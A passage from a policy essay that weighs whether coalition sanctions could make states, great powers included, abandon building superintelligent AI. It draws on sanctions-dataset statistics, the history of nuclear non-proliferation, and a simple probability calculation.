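The averages come from a very different mix of disputes than a halt regime would face. Almost half the TIES cases are purely about trade, and 71 more are US demands that other countries exempt US citizens from the International Criminal Court. The United States was the target 103 times, more than any other country, and China about 45 times. But many of those disputes were presumably about trade, and a government gives up little power by dropping a tariff.

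No case in these collections closely resembles a coalition using sanctions to make a great power abandon a technology it considers decisive. The early nuclear powers provide little evidence, because Miller notes that Washington rarely used sanctions against nuclear programmes before 1964, by which time Britain, France and China had all tested a bomb. China tested its bomb under an American trade embargo, but the United States had imposed that embargo over the Korean War.

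The threat stage also affects which average success rate to use. Once a halt regime has announced its penalties, the states that depend most on its members will probably stay out of the race. Any state that goes ahead has already decided that it can withstand the penalties. An estimate for such a state should therefore start from the success rate of imposed sanctions, which is 30 per cent in the invented example. A great power would probably be less likely to give in than the average target.

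Members of a halt might be more determined than most senders in the data, who often had little at stake. That should raise the chance of success, but nobody can estimate by how much from such low-stakes cases.

Even a high success rate could be too low. Suppose three non-members could each build ASI, and each has an independent 72 per cent chance of giving way at some stage. The chance that all three do so is

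0.72³ ≈ 37 per cent

Fuhrmann reads Miller's work as implying that far more than nine states would have nuclear weapons today without American policy. Limiting the spread to nine is an achievement for non-proliferation, but a halt regime would fail if even one state built ASI.
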